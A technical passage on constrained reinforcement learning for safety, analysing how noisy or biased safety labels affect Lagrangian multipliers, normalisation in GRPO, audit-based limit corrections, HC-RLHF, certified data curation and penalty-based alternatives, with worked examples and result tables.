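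Normalising each part first removes this side effect. In the method by Girgis and colleagues, the reward weight and the multipliers always add up to one, so raising one still lowers the others, but the amount no longer depends on the spread within each group. But normalising first also changes the problem, because training rescales both reward and cost, so a multiplier no longer gives the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost.

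### Results in a grid, on the road and in arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues tested both versions in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Combining first pushed both violation rates close to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first made training steadier and let violations rise towards their limits, so the agent reached the goal more often.

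Fixed weights had the same problem. When training combined the parts first, even a lava weight of 0.01 almost eliminated visits to lava. The formula may explain why. If every attempt in a group reaches the goal, the rewards are identical and only the costs differ, so dividing by the small remaining spread gives even a tiny penalty its full effect.

They also trained a vision-language model with three billion parameters to plan driving routes. The targets were 99% compliance with rules to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The table shows the overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, and how often the car stayed on the drivable area in real scenes.

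| Training method | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes | On drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% |
| Fixed informed weights, combine first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% |
| Fixed informed weights, normalise first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% |
| Moving multipliers, combine first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% |
| Moving multipliers, normalise first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% |
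| Moving multipliers with a critic | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% |

The moving multipliers did much better than the fixed weights, but none of the methods reached 99% on the drivable area. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. When training combined the parts first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance still fell short of the target.

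The third test used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, formatting and whether the answer was an integer. The table gives the share of correct answers. GDPO is an earlier method that also normalises each part first but has no adjusting multipliers.

| Model size | Moving multipliers, combine first | Moving multipliers, normalise first | GDPO |
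|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 62.9% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 76.8% |

The gain in correctness came with longer answers. At seven billion parameters, answers averaged 257 tokens when training normalised first and 120 when it combined first. With a critic, moving multipliers reached 89.1% at this size, so the advantage of normalising first seems specific to GRPO.

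None of these tests included deliberately wrong labels, but we can work out the effect of normalising each part. Suppose harmful answers are rare and half of them go unreported at random. In large groups, the missing reports halve the average difference in measured cost between harmful and safe answers, but they also reduce the standard deviation by about 30%. A fixed weight on the normalised cost therefore keeps about 70% of its effect on true harm, instead of the 50% it would keep without normalising. Normalising doesn't correct the error under a constraint, where the true share of harmful answers can still rise to twice the limit.

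Normalising the safety marks separately can also magnify rare false alarms. If one answer in a group of eight is falsely marked 1 and the others are marked 0, that answer's mark is 2.6 standard deviations above average. If training instead subtracted the marks, with a multiplier of 1, from an uncorrelated reward with a standard deviation of 1 and then normalised the result, the false mark would lower the answer's score by only about 0.8 standard deviations.

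### Interference between objectives

One objective can improve while another gets worse for reasons other than normalisation. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of training a language model on several objectives, including a Lagrangian method with adjusting multipliers.

In a test of instruction following, the Lagrangian method scored highest on obeying the user's requirements, at 0.755 compared with 0.693 for equal fixed weights. But it scored only 0.582 on conciseness, below the minimum of 0.85 set by its constraint. Equal fixed weights scored 0.904 on conciseness without any constraint. The test rewarded longer answers as a proxy for helpfulness, so the helpfulness and conciseness objectives conflicted.

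Results on mathematics problems depended heavily on the language model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy under the Lagrangian method fell by at least 0.10 from its peak and ended at about 0.44. Accuracy with equal fixed weights ended lower, at about 0.36 on average over three runs, but the answers were much shorter. On Qwen3-1.7B, the Lagrangian method improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together, while equal fixed weights lost accuracy late in training. An adjusting multiplier can therefore reduce interference, but doesn't reliably prevent it or guarantee that training meets the limit.

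Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a rule about small training steps. A small step improves an objective if answers that score better on it also tend to have higher combined scores. The average change in the objective is proportional to the covariance between its score and the combined score among answers to the same prompt.

The same rule shows how wrong safety labels can reverse the direction of training. Let c be the true harm of an answer, ĉ its label and r its reward. The change in average harm is proportional to:

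Cov(c, r) − λ·Cov(c, ĉ)

In an invented example, a fifth of answers are harmful, so the variance of c is 0.16. Harmful answers also tend to earn more reward, and the covariance between harm and reward is 0.04. With correct labels and a fixed weight of 0.5, the expression is 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.16 = −0.04, so harm falls. If 30% of the labels flip at random, the covariance between harm and labels falls to 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064. The expression is then 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.064 = 0.008, so harm rises.

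Under a separate constraint, the same flipped labels make 38% of answers appear harmful. If the limit is below 38%, the multiplier rises, and harm starts to fall again once the multiplier passes 0.625. But if the limit is below 30%, false alarms alone can keep the multiplier rising, as in the car example.

Lu and Jiang also ran a safety test in which the measure of harmlessness was almost useless. They scored answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with a classifier that detects toxic language but not polite answers that help with something dangerous. The average harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training. As with any blind spot, neither design could use this measure to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

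## What makes a separate constraint less sensitive to bad labels?

A policy cannot learn to avoid a danger that its labels never mark, whether safety is a separate constraint or part of the reward. Designers can do more about other label errors, but each remedy requires knowing something about the error.

### Correcting the limit for flipped labels

If the rate of random flips is known, the designer can adjust the limit to match. Let p again be the share of safe trips that the labels mark unsafe, and q the share of unsafe trips that they mark safe. A true limit of d then corresponds to a measured limit of:

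d′ = p + (1 − p − q)d

In the car example, the limit d is 0.2. Suppose 10% of labels flip and the car is unsafe on exactly 20% of its trips. The labels correctly mark 18% of all trips unsafe and wrongly mark another 8%, so the measured cost is 0.26. Raising the limit on measured cost from 0.2 to 0.26 increases the constrained car's true cost from 0.125 to 0.2 and its reward from 0.23 to 0.36.

Offset and scale errors have similar corrections. The table uses the first trade-off curve, 2c − c². With the corrected settings, both designs reach a true cost of 0.2 in every row.

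| Label error | True cost under the uncorrected constraint | Corrected limit | Corrected fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of violations unreported | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| Offset of +0.1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| Offset of +0.25 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Random flips of 10% | 0.125 | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| Random flips of 20% | 0 | 0.32 | 2.7 |

To correct a fixed penalty for label errors, the designer only needs to know how much the errors shrink the contrast between safe and unsafe trips. Correcting a constraint also requires knowing the offset the errors add.

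*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to test whether a finished language model's failure rate is below a limit when another language model judges its answers. The paper estimates the judge's error rates from a small audit sample that people and the judge both label. The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that the judge flagged, and the miss rate is the share of bad answers that it passed.

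Suppose auditors check 200 of the car's trips and find 160 safe and 40 unsafe. If the labels flagged 16 of the safe trips and missed 4 of the unsafe ones, both estimated rates are 10%. Their standard errors are about 2.4 and 4.7 percentage points. Mistakes in these estimates carry through to the true cost:

error in c = [(1 − d)·(error in p) − d·(error in q)] / (1 − p − q)

With these figures, overestimating p by one percentage point raises the true cost by one point, while overestimating q by one point lowers it by a quarter of a point. If the audit estimates the false-alarm rate at 12% when the true rate is 10%, the measured limit becomes 0.276 and the car is unsafe on 22% of its trips. Sampling error in both estimates gives the true cost a 95% range of roughly 0.15 to 0.25.

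Feng and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by lowering the threshold by 1.645 standard errors, which keeps the chance of approving an unsafe model at about 5%. With the audit above and 10,000 cheap labels, the threshold falls from 0.26 to about 0.224. Training the car with that limit would give it a true cost of about 0.155 and a reward of 0.29. Feng and colleagues also found that known bounds on the judge's error rates can make the estimates more precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a small expert-labelled sample with many cheap labels to estimate a failure rate.

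Strict limits need much larger audits. If the limit is 0.01 and the labels flag 2% of safe trips as unsafe, an audit of 1,000 safe trips gives a false-alarm rate with a standard error of 0.0044, nearly half the limit. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the limit would take about 20,000 safe trips.

The policy also keeps changing after the audit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a correction based on the two error rates still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. A correction based on the average gap between careful and cheap labels stops working when that share changes. For example, suppose auditors check an early version of the car that is unsafe on half its trips. If 10% of the labels are flipped, false alarms and misses cancel out, so the gap is zero. A designer who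 relied on the gap would leave the limit at 0.2, and the car would again end up at 0.125.

Cheap labels may add little to a single audit of a finished policy. With the 200 careful labels alone, the standard error for a true cost of 0.2 is 0.028, and adding many cheap labels and correcting them reduces it only to about 0.027. Lee and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on comparisons of chatbot answers and found none accurate enough to beat human labels alone. Cheap labels are useful in training, though, because the audited error rates can also apply to later policies, while the audited cost applies only to the policy that was checked.

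Training can change the error rates too. If the car shifts to violations that the labels miss 30% of the time instead of 10%, a measured limit of 0.26 allows a true cost of 0.27. Designers therefore need to repeat the audit on recent behaviour, including trips labelled safe, because any violations the labels miss will be among them. The auditors also have to judge safety correctly, which Feng and colleagues point out is difficult because people disagree about it.

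### Allowing for too little data

Having too few labels can make an unsafe policy look safe, even if every label is correct. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, limits the chance of releasing a language model that met its safety constraint by luck.

The method starts by dividing the prompts into a training set and a test set. It then trains the language model with a moving multiplier under a stricter constraint than usual:

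average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

K is larger when the developer wants more confidence and smaller when the training batches and the test set are larger. After training, the cost model scores the language model's answers to the test prompts, and the method calculates an upper confidence bound on their average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the trained model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model. The test prompts have to be separate from the training prompts because training can produce a model that looks safe only on the prompts used to train it.

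Suppose the limit is 0, the scores have a standard deviation of 4, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of error. To pass, a model's average score must be below −0.16 on a test of 1,000 answers, or below −0.52 on a test of 100. A model that averages −0.3 therefore passes only the larger test. The training constraint is even stricter, requiring an average of about −2.9 with batches of 64 and the paper's scaling.

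The chance that HC-RLHF returns a model whose average cost exceeds the limit is provably no higher than the chosen error rate. The proof assumes that the average test score is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. In 30 trials with the error rate set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. That fits the guarantee, but a true failure rate as high as 9.5% is still plausible. Every model passed the final test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe one.

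A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each method had only one run per limit.

Biased labels can still let an unsafe model pass the final test because the test uses the learned cost model's scores. If the cost model scores every answer 1 too low, answers with a correct average of 0.8 appear to average −0.2 and pass the 1,000-answer test. A larger test only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The stricter training constraint may compensate for a small error of this kind, but the guarantee does not cover such errors.

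HC-RLHF may be especially vulnerable to offsets because it fits its cost model only to comparisons between answers. Safe RLHF also uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, which give its cost model a zero point.

Careful human labels for the final test would avoid both problems. For example, if people checked 45 randomly chosen answers and found none unsafe, the developer could be 90% confident that fewer than about 5% of all answers to such prompts were unsafe.

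### Checking noisy rankings against clean labels

*Certified Safety Curation*, published in September 2026, uses clean labels in this way, but to check training data instead of a finished policy. Its method is for robots that learn from recordings of earlier runs. A labeller picks the safer of two short clips, and a network learns from these choices to score whole runs. The robot then learns by imitating the runs that score safest, so there is no multiplier to oscillate.

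The method uses a separate set of clean labels to decide how many runs to keep. It draws 200 recorded runs at random, and the labeller marks whether each one exceeded the cost limit. The method then selects the 15% of all runs that score safest and tests whether at most 25% of them are unsafe. If this selection passes, the method tests progressively larger ones until one fails, and certifies the last one that passed. If the first selection fails, the method returns a cautious selection and reports it as uncertified.

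About 30 of the 200 labelled runs will fall in the first selection. By a rough binomial calculation, the test can pass with a 10% error rate only if at most four of them are unsafe. The share of unsafe runs in the sample therefore has to be well below 25%, because such a small sample could be misleading.

The researchers flipped up to 30% of the comparison labels but kept the 200 labels clean. The rate of false certification reached the stated 10% limit only once and never exceeded it. The rankings did get worse, and with 30% of the comparison labels flipped, the share of safe runs among those selected fell by 0.05 to 0.14 on the navigation tasks and by 0.38 on a swimming task. Bad comparisons can therefore make the method's selections worse and reduce the number of certificates, but they do not invalidate the check.

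The guarantee would no longer hold if the 200 clean labels were corrupted in the same way. Suppose 40% of the first selection is unsafe but half of the unsafe runs go unreported, so it appears 20% unsafe. By the same binomial calculation, it would pass about a quarter of the time, compared with about 0.15% with correct labels. Random flips at equal rates would instead make the test stricter, because they make a mostly safe selection look less safe.

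The 10% figure limits false certificates as a share of all attempts, including those where the method issues none, so more than 10% of the certificates it does issue can be false. On one navigation task, it issued a certificate in only 5% of attempts, and every one was false. A certificate is more trustworthy on tasks where the method issues them often.

Safe training data does not guarantee a safe policy. The data selected for the swimming task was only 14.5% unsafe, but the robot trained on it had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. The trained policies met the limit on 12 of 15 tasks, although the method could certify the data on only four. Direct tests of the finished policies, using 2,000 new episodes each, could certify that the average cost was within the limit on ten tasks. Direct testing gives stronger evidence, but it requires running a policy that may be unsafe.

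### Replacing the multiplier with a large fixed penalty

PID control and optimistic updates reduce a multiplier's oscillations, and normalising reward and costs separately stops one multiplier from disturbing the other weights. But none of these methods corrects the labels. Zhu and Kang found a similar limitation in training with a single reward. Five newer algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO when trained on wrong reference answers. Accuracy on a hard mathematics benchmark began to collapse after 400 steps of training on these answers, while it kept improving with clean data.

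Pandit and colleagues remove the multiplier entirely. Like the constant-weight penalty in the robot tests, their rectified penalty, with weight w, applies only to average cost above the limit:

maximise J_R(π) − w·max(0, J_C(π) − d)

If rewards always lie between −R_max and R_max, and w is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective provably exceeds the limit by at most ε. It also earns at least as much reward as the best permitted policy.

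The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy exceeds the limit by more than ε. Its penalty is then greater than wε, which is at least R_max, so its total score is below zero. A permitted policy has no penalty, so its score is its average reward. The proof assumes that at least one permitted policy has a nonnegative average reward. That policy would score higher than the best policy, which is a contradiction. If rewards can be negative, a weight of 2R_max/ε is enough.

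For the car, R_max is 1, so the theorem requires a weight of 100 to keep the violation below 0.01. But with perfect training, any weight above λ*, which is 1.6 here, is enough.

A larger weight should do no harm in theory, but Pandit and colleagues found that it reduced helpfulness in practice. With a weight of 30, their cost model rated all of the language model's answers safe, but many had low reward scores.

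Noise in the measured cost may be part of the reason. Suppose each update applies the penalty only when the cost measured from a fresh sample of 100 correct labels is above the limit of 0.2. A car with a true cost slightly below the limit will sometimes measure above it and get the full penalty. By a rough calculation that assumes small policy steps, the true cost would be about 0.19 with a penalty weight of 5 and 0.15 with a weight of 30. These mistakes do not build up in a multiplier, but each one has a larger effect when the penalty is heavier.

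The rectified penalty removes the feedback loop, but it still compares measured cost with a limit, so the theorem bounds only the measured violation. If the labels are 0.1 too low, a car with a penalty weight of 5 settles at a true cost of 0.30, the same as under a moving multiplier. If the labels are 0.25 too high, the penalty always applies. Its weight cannot grow without bound, but a weight of 5 is enough to keep the car at zero cost and zero reward.

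Pandit and colleagues also use the penalty to choose among several answers from a trained model. They note that sampling more answers may not lead to a better choice when the reward and cost models contain errors. Each extra answer is another chance to pick one that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

### Relaxing a limit that no policy can meet

When false alarms make a limit unattainable, the designer can let it relax at a price. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, developed this approach for tasks where nobody knows in advance which limits are realistic, such as dividing a budget among many users. If x is the amount of relaxation and h(x) is its price, the problem becomes:

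maximise J_R(π) − h(x) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + x

The limit relaxes until the penalty for relaxing it slightly more would equal the reward gained. At that point, the marginal penalty equals the multiplier. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro prove that such a balance exists, and that it is unique if the marginal penalty keeps rising as the limit relaxes. Because some relaxed limit can always be met, false alarms no longer make the multiplier grow forever.

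The table shows the car's true cost under several invented prices.

| Price of relaxation | Correct labels | Offset of +0.25 | Half of violations unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation allowed | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5x² | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.67 |
| 20x² | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.8x | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

With a penalty of 5x², the car with the offset earns a reward of 0.23 instead of nothing, but a car with correct labels exceeds its limit by 0.13. Raising the penalty to 20x² reduces this violation to about 0.04, but the car with the offset then earns nothing. Any quadratic penalty low enough for that car to earn a reward also lets a car with correct labels exceed the limit by at least 0.038.

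A constant penalty per unit of relaxation avoids this problem if the designer sets it well. At 1.8 per unit, the penalty exceeds the 1.6 that relaxation would gain with correct labels, so the limit stays at 0.2. With the offset, the car settles at 0.10. Capping the multiplier at 1.8 gives the same results, as does a rectified penalty with a weight of 1.8, since the smallest relaxation that permits a policy equals the policy's measured excess over the limit.

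The right penalty depends on λ*, which the designer usually does not know. Relaxing the constraint also makes unreported violations more harmful. When half of violations go unreported, relaxing it at any penalty in the table takes the car further over its limit.

A multiplier can grow because of false alarms or because the task really is too dangerous to perform within the limit, so its growth alone isn't a sufficient reason to relax the limit. Auditors can distinguish the two causes by checking a sample of the trips labeled unsafe. If nearly all of them were safe, the designer can raise the limit to account for the false alarms. For example, if false alarms add 0.25 to the measured cost, raising the measured limit to 0.45 brings the car to its intended true cost of 0.2.
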